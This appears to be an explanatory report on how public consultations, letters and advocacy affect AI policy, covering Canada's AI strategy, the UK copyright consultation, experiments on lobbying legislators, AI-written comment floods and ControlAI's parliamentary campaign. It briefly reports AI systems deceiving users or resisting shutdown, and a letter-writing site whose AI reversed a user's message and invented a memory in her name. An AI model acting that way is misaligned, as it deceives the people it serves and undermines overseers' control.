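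Scassa found that the summary's conclusion differs from its body. In the body, respondents ask for "meaningful regulation", strict liability laws and penalties. In the conclusion, ISED reports a general consensus around certification, audits and AI literacy, which would require much less of companies. The conclusion mentions strict liability only as a security measure. Law professor Michael Geist ran the task force's reports through two language models and also concluded that the government had made opinions look more united than they were. Scassa notes, though, that people can slant a summary without AI. She also credits ISED for disclosing its use of AI and publishing the data straight away, because this allowed outsiders to check its work.

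### What the Canadian strategy did with the answers

The government released its strategy, *AI for All*, on 4 June 2026, with more than C$2 billion in spending, according to Global Government Forum's *Canada publishes new national AI strategy with focus on trust and sovereignty*. In the foreword to ISED's *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, Solomon cites the 11,000 submissions and writes that the strategy "reflects their voices, their concerns, and their ambitions".

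Some measures match what respondents asked for. They wanted certification standards, clear disclosure of AI use and education through libraries. The government promised a certification programme for trustworthy AI products, work on labelling AI-generated content, and a literacy scheme that includes public libraries. It also promised new laws on privacy and online safety, and C$50 million for the Canadian AI Safety Institute, which tests AI models and researches their risks.

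The government did less to meet other requests. Creators asked for a right to consent and for fair payment, but the government's measures on culture include a C$50 million programme to help them use AI. Many respondents wanted penalties for companies that break AI rules, but the actions that deal specifically with safe AI systems consist of research, testing, standards, certification and cooperation with companies. The government also set a target of raising business adoption of AI from 12% to 60% by 2034, which will probably disappoint people who had warned against premature deployment.

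There is little sign that the public's answers led to even the measures that match them. The task force and other organisations had also asked for AI literacy and ways to check that AI systems are trustworthy. When ISED opened the consultation, its stated goals were already safe adoption, Canadian AI champions, sovereign infrastructure, and trust, skills and safety. The strategy's six pillars cover all of these and add a new one on international alliances. According to BetaKit, Solomon's office originally planned to present the strategy by the end of 2025, two months after the consultation closed, which would have left little time to change direction.

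If the submissions had an effect, it was most likely on the prominence of trust in the strategy. Trust was part of the last goal on the October list, and in June the government called it the strategy's "north star". But to explain in the strategy why trust matters, the government cites an international survey that ranked Canada 42nd of 47 countries for trust in AI, and figures showing that half of Canadians see AI as a threat to humanity. Events had also put pressure on Solomon, who had pushed OpenAI for stronger safety measures after it emerged that the company had flagged the ChatGPT account of a mass shooter in British Columbia. The public's answers clearly got officials' attention and may have affected the text, but the government would probably have adopted much the same strategy without them.

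### The UK's four options for copyright

The UK government's consultation, which ran from December 2024 to February 2025, was about a narrower question: when may AI companies train their models on copyrighted work? LexBlog lists the four options:

- **Option 0:** leave the law as it is.
- **Option 1:** strengthen copyright so that companies need a licence in all cases.
- **Option 2:** create a broad exception for data mining, which means copying works in bulk so that software can analyse them.
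- **Option 3:** create such an exception but let copyright owners opt out.

The government preferred the opt-out, which would have let AI companies train on a novelist's books unless she objected. Under the licensing option, the companies would have needed her permission first.

The UK government received more than 11,500 responses to its consultation on copyright and AI, 10,112 of them through its online survey. Squire Patton Boggs' *A year on from UK government consultation on copyright and artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that 88% of the online respondents supported compulsory licensing, 7% wanted to leave the law unchanged and 3%, or about 300 people and organisations, backed the opt-out. IPWatchdog's *Respondents to UK AI Consultation Overwhelmingly Want AI Companies to License Copyrighted* (2025) quotes Ellie Peers of the Writers' Guild of Great Britain, who calls for stronger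 enforcement to end the "industrial-scale theft" of creators' work.

On 18 March 2026 the government published its final report and dropped its preference for the opt-out. According to *A masterclass in can-kicking* (2026), by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, ministers backed none of the four options, so companies still need a licence to copy protected works in the UK for commercial AI training. Lawyers disagree about how final this is. Simmons & Simmons say the government shelved the opt-out and ruled out the broad exception, while Osborne Clarke, another firm, says all options remain open.

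This was a partial victory for the 88%, who had asked for a stronger law. The existing law, which 7% had chosen, stayed in place.

### Why ministers retreated

Lewis Silkin's *Opt out cop out* (2026) describes the change as a U-turn after a significant backlash. The survey responses were part of that backlash. The music, publishing and film industries also lobbied ministers, famous artists spoke out, and members of the House of Lords, the unelected upper chamber of Parliament, tried to change the law.

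The Lords had the most direct leverage. They can't normally block a government bill for good, but they can amend it and send it back to the elected House of Commons, which delays it. In 2025 they tried to add protections for copyright owners to the government's Data (Use and Access) Bill. According to Berry and Huang, lawyers at Linklaters, the dispute ended in a compromise. The Lords didn't get their protections, but the new Act required the government to publish a report on AI and copyright and an economic assessment of every option in the consultation. Complete Music Update (2025), a music industry news service, adds that ministers promised an interim progress report to head off the Lords' amendments. The 88% and 3% figures appeared in that progress report on 15 December 2025, and the public might have waited longer for them without the Lords.

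Newspapers also had a stake in the outcome because they own copyrights that AI companies want to use. As the consultation closed in February 2025, many British newspapers ran the same "Make It Fair" message on their front pages.

According to Complete Music Update, the backlash began early in 2025, and ministers indicated at various points before the December report that they no longer had a preferred option. This suggests that the published count didn't prompt their initial shift. They already had access to the responses, so the scale of the opposition may have influenced them privately, but they were also hearing about it from industry bodies, newspaper front pages and the House of Lords.

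Ministers would probably have dropped the opt-out even if nobody had filled in the survey, since the other pressures would still have been there. It is harder to say what would have happened without the wider campaign, because the campaign presumably persuaded many people to respond. Squire Patton Boggs treats the survey result as a measure of the campaign's success. The individual writers and musicians who took part were mostly non-experts in AI and were defending their own livelihoods, but they had an organised industry behind them, which people who fear that AI systems will escape human control usually lack.

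The American case makes it even less likely that the number of responses alone was enough. Individuals in the United States sent the White House roughly 8,800 letters about copyright in early 2025, close to the total of about 8,900 British responses in favour of compulsory licensing, and got nothing visible in return. British opponents, however, had a specific proposal to attack and allies in Parliament who could delay a bill the government wanted. Their campaign reached the decision step of influence, because the government dropped its plan. The responses helped show how unpopular the plan was with creators, but ministers would most likely have dropped it without them.

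### Open questions and fixed options

Fixed options make it harder for a government to hide an unwelcome result. An official can describe thousands of essays as support for a "balanced approach", but a figure of 3% is hard to reinterpret. Counting the answers also takes little time and requires no language model, and opponents can quote the result in a headline or a parliamentary debate.

TechRadar's *The UK government gets it spectacularly wrong on AI* misquotes the result, claiming in its full headline that just 3% of "the public" agreed with the government. The figure is 3% of the people who chose to answer an online survey about copyright. Like the Americans who wrote to the White House, they were not a cross-section of the public. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Government publishes progress report on copyright and AI*, the government said that the result partly reflected the large number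 of creators who had responded. Respondents from the technology sector preferred the two exceptions. The 88% is still good evidence that a great many creators objected. Counts are also easy to inflate, especially now that AI can write any number of responses that look separate.

Fixed options also limit respondents to the positions the government chose to list. A songwriter who would have accepted AI training in return for a small automatic payment, for instance, had no matching option. The percentages exclude the roughly 1,400 responses submitted outside the online survey.

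Open questions are better at bringing up issues officials haven't thought of. In Canada, 27% of entries discussed the environment by BetaKit's count, although none of the 26 questions mentioned it. This matters for unfamiliar AI risks because a ministry that has never considered a danger won't list it as an answer option. However, the influence of open answers depends on how they are summarized, and unusual views are the easiest to leave out.

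A government can combine the two designs by asking people to choose an option and then explain why. It can also count the open answers by category afterwards. ISED's software had already sorted the Canadian answers by question, topic and sentiment, so the ministry could have published the size of each category alongside its summary. Readers could then have used the published dataset to check how much scepticism the phrase "balanced approach" covered.

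## Field experiments on letters and calls to legislators

The British opt-out plan had so many opponents that nobody can say which of them ministers gave way to. In a field experiment, researchers avoid this problem by choosing some legislators at random, arranging for constituents to contact only those, and then comparing their votes with those of the other legislators.

The random choice matters because campaigners don't usually pick their targets at random. Suppose legislators who get many letters about AI safety vote for a safety bill twice as often as legislators who get few. The letters may have persuaded them, but people also prefer to write to legislators who seem likely to listen, and voters worried about AI may have elected someone who already shared their concern. Choosing at random who receives letters rules out both of these explanations. If there are enough legislators, both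 groups will contain similar shares of Democrats, committee members and legislators who had already made up their minds. If the group that received letters then votes differently by more than chance would explain, the letters caused the difference.

The main experiments took place in American state legislatures, and none was about AI.

### Emails in New Hampshire, phone calls in Michigan

Daniel Bergan of Michigan State University published the New Hampshire study in 2009. He worked with a coalition campaigning for smoke-free workplaces, which used software to send its supporters' emails to chosen legislators. Porter Magee (2020) reports in *Experiments in Advocacy* that Bergan randomly assigned 120 legislators to receive the emails or not, and that the emails increased support on two pivotal votes. Bergan (2023), in *How to get responses from your legislator*, puts the increase at about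 20 percentage points.

That effect is large, but the estimate is imprecise. If 60 legislators received emails and 60 did not, and about half of them would have voted yes anyway, chance alone would produce a gap of 10 points or more over a quarter of the time, and a gap of more than about 18 points one time in 20. On these assumptions, the true effect could be from about 2 to 38 points. Published results from small experiments also tend to be too high, because journals prefer clear findings and a small study usually produces one only when its estimate is large.

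In 2011, Bergan and Richard Cole tested phone calls during a campaign for a Michigan bill that would make schools adopt anti-bullying policies (*Call Your Legislator*, 2015). They sorted the legislators by party, chamber, past votes on bullying and other characteristics, then randomly assigned them to get no calls or a target of 22, 33 or 65. A consulting firm phoned households in the chosen districts, read out a short script about the bill, and connected people who agreed to help directly to their legislator's office. Of the 148 legislators in the experiment, those assigned any calls were about 12 percentage points more likely to vote for the bill. Sorting the legislators first made the estimate more precise, but with so few of them, the true effect could still be much smaller or larger.

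Legislators assigned 65 calls were no more likely to support the bill than those assigned 22. Bergan suggests that state legislators hear from constituents so rarely that a handful of calls is enough. He may be right, but the experiment was too small to test this well. If the four groups were roughly equal in size, each had about 37 legislators, and a difference of less than roughly 20 percentage points between two groups could easily have been due to chance.

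It's also unclear whether phoning works better than emailing. Bergan wrote in the conclusion to the 2009 study (reproduced in Better Democracy NZ's *Does Grassroots Lobbying Work?* (2009)) that he had expected it to, because polls showed that legislators paid more attention to calls and visits. The email estimate was higher than the phone estimate, but they come from different states and bills, and the margins of error are wide.

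The Michigan callers were ordinary people, many of whom had probably never planned to call a legislator, but a nonprofit chose the bill, the timing and the message. The experiment therefore measured what non-experts can do in an organised campaign, and is weaker evidence about someone who writes alone.

### What 12 points means in votes

Suppose a campaign gets constituents to contact 50 members of a 100-seat chamber, and each of the 50 becomes 12 percentage points more likely to vote yes. The expected gain is 50 × 0.12 = 6 votes. If the bill needs 51 votes and would otherwise have got 47, the expected total rises to 53 and the bill will probably pass. If it would have got 40, it still fails, and if it would have got 55, it would have passed anyway.

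The gain of six votes is only an average. If 30 of the 50 would otherwise have voted no, an average gain of six requires the campaign to give each of those 30 a one in five chance of switching. If they decide independently, the campaign has about an 88% chance of passing a bill that starts four votes short, but only about a 24% chance of passing one that starts eight short. In practice legislators also follow their party leaders and each other, which makes the result less predictable.

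The number of votes gained also depends on which legislators are contacted and how large the effect is. If 48 of the 50 already supported the bill, the campaign could gain at most two votes. If the true effect of contact is 4 percentage points instead of 12, the expected gain in the original example falls from six votes to two.

### Telling legislators what their districts think

A phone call could change a legislator's vote by informing them about opinion in the district, or by making them worry about how the caller will vote in the next election. In *Can learning constituency opinion affect how legislators vote?*, Butler and Nickerson (2011) tested the effect of information alone. They surveyed 10,690 New Mexicans about the governor's spending proposals before a special session in 2008, and gave a randomly chosen half of the legislators the results for their own districts. Those legislators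 were much more likely than the others to vote in line with local opinion.

A good local poll might achieve some of what a letter campaign does, which is encouraging for anyone who thinks politicians underestimate public concern about AI. But the poll could backfire if it shows that people in the district oppose a bill.

New Mexico has only 112 legislators, however, and later work on the data shows how imprecise estimates from such a small group can be. Coppock (2015), in *Information Spillovers*, argued that legislators had passed the results on to colleagues, and that the total effect was about twice as large as originally reported. Coppock (2017) withdrew this conclusion because of a coding error. His corrected best estimate was that receiving the results directly cut support for the bill by 25 points, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a cut of 62.5 points to a rise of 17.5. The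 correction leaves open whether the results influenced legislators who heard about them from colleagues. It doesn't refute Butler and Nickerson, who made a simpler comparison.

Legislators may also ignore information they have to look up. In *Correcting Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion Among American Elected Officials* (2020), Kalla and Porter invited 2,346 legislators to use an online dashboard of their constituents' opinions. Only 11% opened it in one experiment and 2.3% in another, and those who did were no better at judging what their constituents thought.

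### Experiments that found no effect

Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023) ran four experiments in *The Limits of Lobbying* in which a lobbyist gave randomly chosen legislators information about a bill or budget item. They measured whether the legislators then publicly supported it by cosponsoring the bill or tweeting about it. The last column of the table adjusts for differences between bills.

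| Who lobbied | Measure of support | Control group | Lobbied group | Adjusted difference (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citizen advocate, in person, 2016 | Cosponsorship | 16.3% | 13.5% | −1.2 points (2.1) |
| College lobbyist, by email, 2016 | Tweet | 2.9% | 1.4% | −1.4 points (1.4) |
| College lobbyist, by email and post, 2017 | Tweet | 3.4% | 2.4% | −0.9 points (1.7) |
| Trade association president, by email, 2018 | Tweet | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0 points (0.0) |

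We can't learn much from the tweets, because hardly any legislators tweeted, whether or not a lobbyist had contacted them. The citizen advocate is more relevant. He was a disabled veteran and former legislative intern who wanted the state to help other veterans, and he met 22 of the 24 legislators assigned to him. His estimated effect on cosponsorship, plus or minus two standard errors, ranges from about −5 to +3 points, so he almost certainly didn't increase it by anything like 12 points.

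A member of the legislature's own staff gave the same briefing to other legislators, and 26.7% of them cosponsored. But the staffer happened to get more of the popular bills. After adjustment, the cosponsorship rate in his group was 4 points higher than in the control group, with a standard error of 3.1, so the difference could easily be chance. Camp and colleagues conclude that legislators trust neutral staff more than advocates. That is plausible, and an earlier experiment with the same staffer did find an effect.

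These results are compatible with Bergan's. The veteran explained what the bills would do, whereas the callers in Michigan showed legislators that voters in their districts cared. Camp and colleagues also describe a 2020 experiment by Alan Yan in which a call from an interest group's staff had no effect on state legislators, though there was some evidence that calls from constituents influenced them. If constituents matter mainly because they vote, a non-expert doesn't need to know much about AI to have some influence.

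Even so, Camp and colleagues give a good reason to doubt very large effects. Party leaders, journalists, donors, lobbyists and constituents all try to influence the same votes, and they can't all be moving them by 20 points. Contact from constituents probably sways some votes on bills that get little attention, but fewer than the New Hampshire figure suggests.

AI bills resemble the Michigan bill in that few voters choose candidates based on AI policy, and neither party is clearly identified with the issue. But Bergan expects smaller effects on well-publicised, polarising issues, and several AI bills have attracted heavy press coverage and lobbying by large companies. In Congress, constituents also compete with many more people for attention. Noveck testified to a House subcommittee in December 2025 that Americans send Congress more than 81 million communications a year (*The Future of Constituent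 Engagement with Congress*). That is about 150,000 for each member, or more than 400 a day, so 22 calls are much less likely to stand out.

### Personal letters and form letters

A large volume of letters used to show that people cared, because each letter took someone time to write. Email weakened that signal long before chatbots did. *How the Flattened Costs of Grassroots Lobbying Affect Legislator Responsiveness* notes that ten thousand emails now cost about as much to produce as one hundred, and that so many form letters fill inboxes that staff have had to find new ways of interpreting them.

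People who work around state legislatures seem to prefer personal contact. *Turning Out the Grassroots* draws on interviews with 21 environmental activists, lobbyists and legislative staff, and with 22 interns. It found that public feedback draws attention to environmental bills, but that mass email is only modestly effective, and only under rare conditions. Personal conversations by phone or face to face mattered more. The interviews are evidence of what insiders believe, and the New Hampshire experiment suggests that they may underrate email.

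In *A field experiment on legislators' home styles*, Butler, Karpowitz and Pope arranged for real people to send about 1,000 letters to nearly 500 state and federal legislative offices. The offices responded more to requests for help with a problem than to letters about policy. A constituent who wants help after an automated system stopped her benefits may therefore get a better response than one who writes about AI in general, although her case may never reach anyone who works on AI bills.

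Campaign donations can also help people get access to policymakers. Porter Magee describes an experiment in which an advocacy group asked 191 congressional offices for meetings. Senior policymakers were three to four times more likely to make themselves available if the email described the visitors as local campaign donors instead of just constituents.

Even when a letter is read, the reader may discount it because they disagree with it. Bergan describes studies in which local officials judged an imaginary constituent who disagreed with them to know less about the subject. In his own study, on the minimum wage, officials also rated that constituent as less sincere and less representative of the community. But if the writer summarised a study that supported her position, officials thought she understood the issue better, and they didn't rate her lower on anything else. Saying only that she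 had read a lot about the issue helped less. Someone writing about AI risk to a sceptical legislator therefore has reason to cite evidence, though Bergan's study measured officials' opinions of the writer, not their votes.

### What a language model could do in 2020

Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner, political scientists at Cornell University, tested whether legislative offices would treat letters written by AI differently from letters written by people. Students wrote left-wing and right-wing letters on six issues, including gun control, policing and taxes. GPT-3, then OpenAI's best language model, wrote more letters based on these examples. In 2020 the researchers sent 32,398 emails, some by students and some by GPT-3, to more than 7,000 state legislators.

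Kreps and Kriner report in Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement* that legislators' offices replied to emails written by GPT-3 only about two percentage points less often than to emails written by people. The reply rates were almost identical on guns and health care, but differed by about four points on policing, taxes and reproductive rights. The sender's apparent race made a larger difference in an experiment cited by Porter Magee, in which state legislators answered 60.5% of emails from "Jake Mueller" and 55.3% of the same emails from "DeShawn Jackson".

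Kreps and Kriner took a reply as a sign that the office found an email credible. This is a loose measure because offices often send standard replies. Several legislators in Camp and colleagues' experiments thanked the lobbyist for his views in a form email that took no position. Equal reply rates therefore show that offices could handle machine-written letters like real ones, but not that anyone read GPT-3's letters carefully and believed them.

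Some letters contained mistakes that revealed AI had written them, such as one in which "Rebecca Johnson" described herself as a single father. Today's models rarely make such mistakes, so the results are best read as a minimum for what AI can now do.

### Comment floods since then

People flooded public consultations before good language models existed, but the mass-produced comments were easy to spot. When the US Federal Communications Commission asked for views on internet regulation in 2017, it received 21.7 million comments. A campaign against net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic equally, generated more than 8 million of them, and one student on the other side sent about 7 million. Only 6% of the comments were unique. Software that looks for duplicates would miss a campaign in which a language model words each message differently.

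In June 2025 the board of Southern California's air-quality regulator voted 7 to 5 to reject rules that would have phased out gas water heaters and furnaces, as Wilkins reports in *Barrage of Emails From AI Politics Platform Defeats Clean Air Initiative*. The board had received more than 20,000 opposing comments through CiviClick, a company that sells AI-powered software for advocacy campaigns, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Southern California air board rejected pollution rules after AI-generated flood of comments* (2026). The agency normally got only a few comments on an item.

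Agency insiders told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly influenced the vote. The rules would have passed if two members had voted the other way, so even a small effect could have been decisive. The consultant who ran the campaign boasted of its success in a sponsored article, but he had a commercial reason to do so. The rules might well have failed without the emails. The gas industry had been fighting the regulator in court, and one board member said she opposed the rules because they would make appliances more expensive.

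It's also unclear how many of the comments were fake. The regulator's cybersecurity team contacted a small sample of the supposed senders. According to ZDNet Korea's *AI로 정부 정책에 영향력 행사...美 대기질 규제안 부결*, five answered, of whom two confirmed sending the message and three said they knew nothing about it. The three denials are alarming, but five answers are too few to estimate how many of the other 20,000 comments were fake. CiviClick's chief executive said the company had contacted more than 500,000 residents and used people's names only with their consent. Nobody has established how much of the text AI wrote, either.

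The Los Angeles Times opinion article *Investigate the AI campaigns flooding public agencies with fake comments* (2026) describes similar complaints about a campaign against clean air rules in the San Francisco Bay Area, where ten residents denied sending emails that carried their names. Green (2026) reports in *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* that the oil company Chevron gave $150,000 to the group behind the campaign. The group claimed victory after regulators recommended a delay.

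AI can also distort the views of people who do take part. In August 2026, a film archivist tried a website that offered to help Californians write to their attorney general about a merger of two film studios. She typed a message thanking him for working to block the merger. She recounts in *I Typed ‘Block the Merger.’ AI Revised it to ‘Drop Your Opposition.’* (The Contrarian) that the site drafted a letter in her name urging him to drop his opposition and including an invented memory of struggling to find work. She could review the draft before sending it, but someone in a hurry might not have read to the end.

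### Checking senders and handling volume

Congressional offices commonly ask for a home address, which helps them set aside mail from outside the district. Asking for an address doesn't stop a campaign that uses the names and addresses of real constituents. Contacting a random sample of senders is a better check. If a regulator reached 100 of them and 60 denied writing, it would have strong grounds for ignoring the number of comments. But checking takes staff time, and the regulator needs to know what it may do with the result. A spokesperson for the Southern California agency said it had no clear rule for excluding AI-generated comments.

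Detecting AI text is less promising. Kreps and Kriner cited detectors that were close to 90% accurate. Suppose an office gets 900 letters written by people and 100 written by AI, and the detector is right about 90% of each. It will flag 90 AI letters and 90 human ones, so half the flagged letters will have been written by people. Detecting AI text also doesn't show whether the sender holds the opinion in the letter, since a constituent may have used a chatbot only to improve her grammar.

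Noveck recommends that Congress use AI to remove duplicates and group similar messages, and that committees ask narrower questions, such as which part of a bill is unclear and what evidence supports a change. The answers are useful even if only one person gives them, so large numbers of identical opinions do less harm. The software can still lose unusual views, as critics of Canada's consultation found.

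In Britain the pressure now comes largely from real people with genuine complaints. One Labour MP's caseworker says half of her office's emails involve AI, according to Media Drum World's *AI clog* (2026). Complaints to councils used to be about two pages long, and a lawyers' group says most are now around ten times that length. Britain's information regulator has told public bodies that an AI-drafted request for information still counts as a request. This seems right, because a chatbot may be the only help available to someone who can't write a formal letter. But councils get no additional money to read the longer documents.

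MPs have more freedom to decide what to answer. UA.News' *British institutions report influx of AI-generated complaints* reports that the office of Graeme Downie, a Labour MP, no longer replies to "click to write to your MP" campaigns, so its staff can concentrate on letters from individual constituents. If other offices do the same, it will be a problem for campaign groups such as ControlAI, which gives supporters a tool for emailing their representatives about AI risk.

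## ControlAI's campaign in the UK Parliament

ControlAI is a non-profit that wants governments to ban superintelligence (AI that would far exceed human ability across nearly all tasks) because it could cause human extinction. In late 2024 its staff began asking British legislators for meetings, and many of those they met had never heard of this danger. By July 2026 more than 125 legislators had signed the group's statement, and in September one of them introduced a bill that ControlAI had drafted.

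The campaign is professional. City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags* names Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn among its backers, and ControlAI had between 9 and 15 employees in 2025 and early 2026, about three of whom worked on the UK Parliament. But Leticia García Martínez, who leads the parliamentary work, trained in economics and international affairs, not computer science. The case therefore shows what a non-expert can achieve by lobbying full time and what ordinary constituents added.

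### How the group won signatures

ControlAI had no contacts in Parliament, so it wrote to legislators without an introduction. Two of its staff usually went to each meeting, explained the risk and asked the legislator to sign a public statement. García Martínez's *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* reports 140 introductory briefings between September 2024 and February 2026, 126 with parliamentarians and 14 with only their staff. About 42% were with MPs, 35% with members of the House of Lords and 22% with members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

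Many parliamentarians were surprised to learn that when an AI system deceives its users or resists being shut down, no engineer has programmed it to do so. One interrupted ControlAI's representative halfway through a briefing to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" After that, the representative brought up practical steps earlier in the conversation.

The statement has three short paragraphs. The first says that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and heads of AI companies have said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The second praises specialised AI, such as systems for science and medicine, but warns that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". The third asks the government to keep its promise of binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems.

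That promise came from Labour's election manifesto, as LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) points out, so a Labour MP could sign without opposing party policy. The statement doesn't mention a ban, and García Martínez writes that the group argued for one later, once legislators understood the problem better. The more than 125 legislators who signed therefore don't necessarily want to prohibit superintelligence.

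Parliamentary staff and MPs who saw the wording early on advised against it, saying nobody would sign a statement containing the word "extinction". ControlAI kept the word, and people still signed.

### How fast support grew

By ControlAI's count, it met 84 parliamentarians between November 2024 and May 2025, and one in three signed, or about 28 people. The number of signatories passed 100 in December 2025. In its report on 2025, which runs to January 2026, ControlAI (2026) puts the number at more than 110 and says that about half of the UK legislators it briefed later signed. The number reached 125 on 5 May 2026. *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) still put it at "more than 125" at the end of July.

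García Martínez recalls that the first ten supporters were the hardest to get. Growth was steady until about 40 or 50, then sped up as supporters introduced the group to colleagues. The figures fit her account up to December 2025, since the campaign gained about five signatures a month before May 2025 and about ten a month afterwards. In early 2026 she wrote that the message was spreading "faster and faster", and she could point to debates and questions in Parliament. But the campaign was again gaining only about five signatures a month, and the total barely grew between May and July 2026. The staff may have been busy with legislation by then, or the most receptive legislators may already have signed.

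The rise from one in three to one in two suggests that a list of respected names makes it easier for others to sign. Early signatories included Des Browne, a former defence secretary, and the list includes a former minister for AI. But some people sign months after a meeting, which would raise the later figure anyway. Legislators who agree to a meeting are probably more sympathetic than those who ignore the request, so we shouldn't expect half of Parliament to sign if ControlAI briefed everyone.

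ControlAI reported all these figures itself. The total number of supporters is probably about right, because the group names them on its website and a legislator who hadn't signed could object. Outsiders have no similar way to check how many meetings it held or what share succeeded.

### What constituents' emails added

In a 2026 evaluation posted on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, lgonza and a co-author tried to separate the effect of ControlAI's email tool from that of its staff. They attributed about 5 to 10 signatures to the more than 10,000 emails that UK subscribers had sent. That is 4% to 8% of all signatures, or one for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails.

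Staff briefings produced many more signatures than emails from constituents did. The evaluation gives a success rate of 48.5% for meetings with people who weren't already supporters. If that rate applies to all of the 160 or so meetings, they produced about 78 signatures. The other 47 or so came from people who signed without a meeting or before it began. Even if emails from constituents produced ten of these, most of the rest presumably came from introductions by colleagues and the group's own messages.

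The emails also had fewer targets than the briefings, because members of the House of Lords, who make up nearly half of the signatories at Westminster, have no constituents. If 10,000 emails were spread evenly across the 650 MPs, each MP would receive about 15.

The estimate could still be too low. García Martínez says that emails from constituents made MPs more aware of the issue. If an MP agreed to a meeting because 15 people had written to her, and then signed after the briefing, the staff would probably get the credit. The estimate could also be too high, because an MP who signed after receiving emails might have heard about the campaign from a colleague. The evaluation doesn't explain how the estimate was made. Unlike in the field experiments on state legislators, nobody randomly chose which MPs would hear from constituents.

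ControlAI could run such a test cheaply by picking half of all constituencies at random, asking its subscribers there to write this month, and asking subscribers elsewhere to write three months later. If noticeably more MPs in the first group than in the second accepted meetings or signed during those three months, the emails would be the likely reason.

Most people who use the tool are in the United States. By January 2026, more than 30,000 people in the two countries had sent over 160,000 messages. ControlAI now counts more than 195,000 messages to American officials and over 100 briefings for members of Congress and their staff. According to the evaluation, only 18 of the people briefed in the first nine months or so were members of Congress. The American figures mainly measure how many people were willing to write, because they don't include an estimate of how many members the messages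 persuaded.

### The comparison with eight other campaigns

The evaluation mainly aimed to find out whether 125 signatures in 16 months was a good result. It compared ControlAI with eight well-known British campaigns, chosen for their variety. The table shows the evaluation's figures and annual rates calculated from them.

| Campaign | Support | Period | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 125 parliamentarians, including about 46 MPs | 16 months | 94, including 35 MPs |
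| Zero Hour, for a climate and nature law | 246 parliamentarians, including 192 MPs | 5.5 years | 45, including 35 MPs |
| People's Pledge, for a referendum on the EU | 87 MPs | 12 months | 87 MPs |
| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, for a climate law | 412 MPs | 3.5 years | 118 MPs |
| Net Zero Scrutiny Group, against net zero policies | About 50 signatories | 3 years | 17 |
| Conservative Environment Network | More than 130 MPs at its peak | 15 years | 9 MPs |
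| Results UK | More than 375 members of parliamentary groups | 40 years | 9 |
| PSC pledge on Palestine | 1,152 local councillors | 2 months | Not comparable |
| Greenpeace's Climate Vote | 223,737 pledges from voters | 12 months | Not comparable |

The paper concludes that ControlAI's campaign was at or near the top for speed, and it did gain more signatures per year than most of the others. But that total includes peers and 32 members of devolved legislatures. ControlAI gained MPs' signatures at the same rate as Zero Hour and far more slowly than the People's Pledge or the Big Ask.

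The paper responds that the other campaigns had a head start. A wealthy Labour donor chaired the People's Pledge, Boris Johnson signed it within ten days, and 61% of the public already supported a referendum. The Big Ask mostly needed MPs to sign an early day motion, a formal motion that rarely leads to a debate. ControlAI began with no contacts and an issue few MPs had thought about. The argument is reasonable, but it depends on the paper's own ratings of how new each issue was and how much each campaign asked of legislators.

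They also have an interest in the result. Both belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that works with ControlAI and that some of ControlAI's staff founded. ControlAI supplied some of the data and commented on a draft. The authors disclosed all of this and invited criticism. That makes the evaluation more useful, but it is still closer to a supporter's case than an independent audit.

At best, the comparison shows that a small team can collect signatures quickly on an unfamiliar issue. The authors also call more funding for ControlAI one of the most cost-effective ways to reduce the risk of extinction from AI. To support that claim, they would need evidence that signatures lead to laws. The government had a climate bill in its legislative programme 18 months after the Big Ask launched. ControlAI's campaign had been running for about as long when a new session of Parliament opened in May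 2026, and the government had no AI bill.

One reason may be that most of ControlAI's supporters were backbench MPs and peers, who can't commit the government to a bill, although the group had also briefed the Prime Minister's office. From late 2024 to the end of 2025, by the evaluation's count, ministers held at least 530 meetings about AI with companies and their allies, and about one with ControlAI.

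### What a signature is worth

One objection to the campaign is that signing a statement carries little political risk for a legislator, since it involves no vote and few constituents will ever ask about it. Co-sponsoring the shutdown amendment that ControlAI helped to write in 2026 was a slightly harder test, and 11 MPs did so. Even if all 11 had also signed the statement, they would make up only about a quarter of the MPs who signed it.

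García Martínez sees a signature as a public sign that a legislator understands the issue and wants others to know. Signing probably carried some risk of ridicule for the first few legislators. The signatures also gave the group a list of legislators it could ask to do more, and some of them went on to speak in debates, question ministers and propose legislation. The total is best read as the number of legislators willing to be associated with the issue.

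Critics can also object that the statement gives only one side of a disputed risk. Its first sentence accurately reports what prominent scientists and company heads have said but leaves out researchers who think the danger is remote. Its warning that superintelligent systems "would" compromise security treats the harm as certain. In a November 2025 written answer, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the government described "considerable debate and uncertainty" about superintelligence but added that people must take the possibility seriously.

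However, a legislator doesn't need to be certain to sign. Even a few per cent chance that superintelligence would kill everyone could justify binding rules for a handful of companies. Campaign statements are rarely balanced, and ministers were hearing from the AI industry several times a week. But the statement would have been more accurate if it had said that superintelligence "could" compromise security, and that change would probably have lost it few signatures.

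### The debates and the shutdown amendment

In January 2026, superintelligence came up in two House of Lords debates, one of them about an international moratorium. On 8 January, one peer asked the government to recognise superintelligence as an extinction threat, prevent its development in the UK and champion an international ban (Parallel Parliament, 2026). ControlAI says its work led to both debates. It probably helped, but this peer also described a lifelong interest in AI that began with a book, *The Silicon Idol*. In *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, Hunt, another supporter of a moratorium, cites warnings from the head of MI5 and the government's AI Security Institute.

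The group's influence is easier to see in the amendment it helped draft. On 18 March 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who supports ControlAI, proposed adding a "last-resort" shutdown power to a government cyber security bill. Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) includes the full text of the amendment, known as new clause 12.

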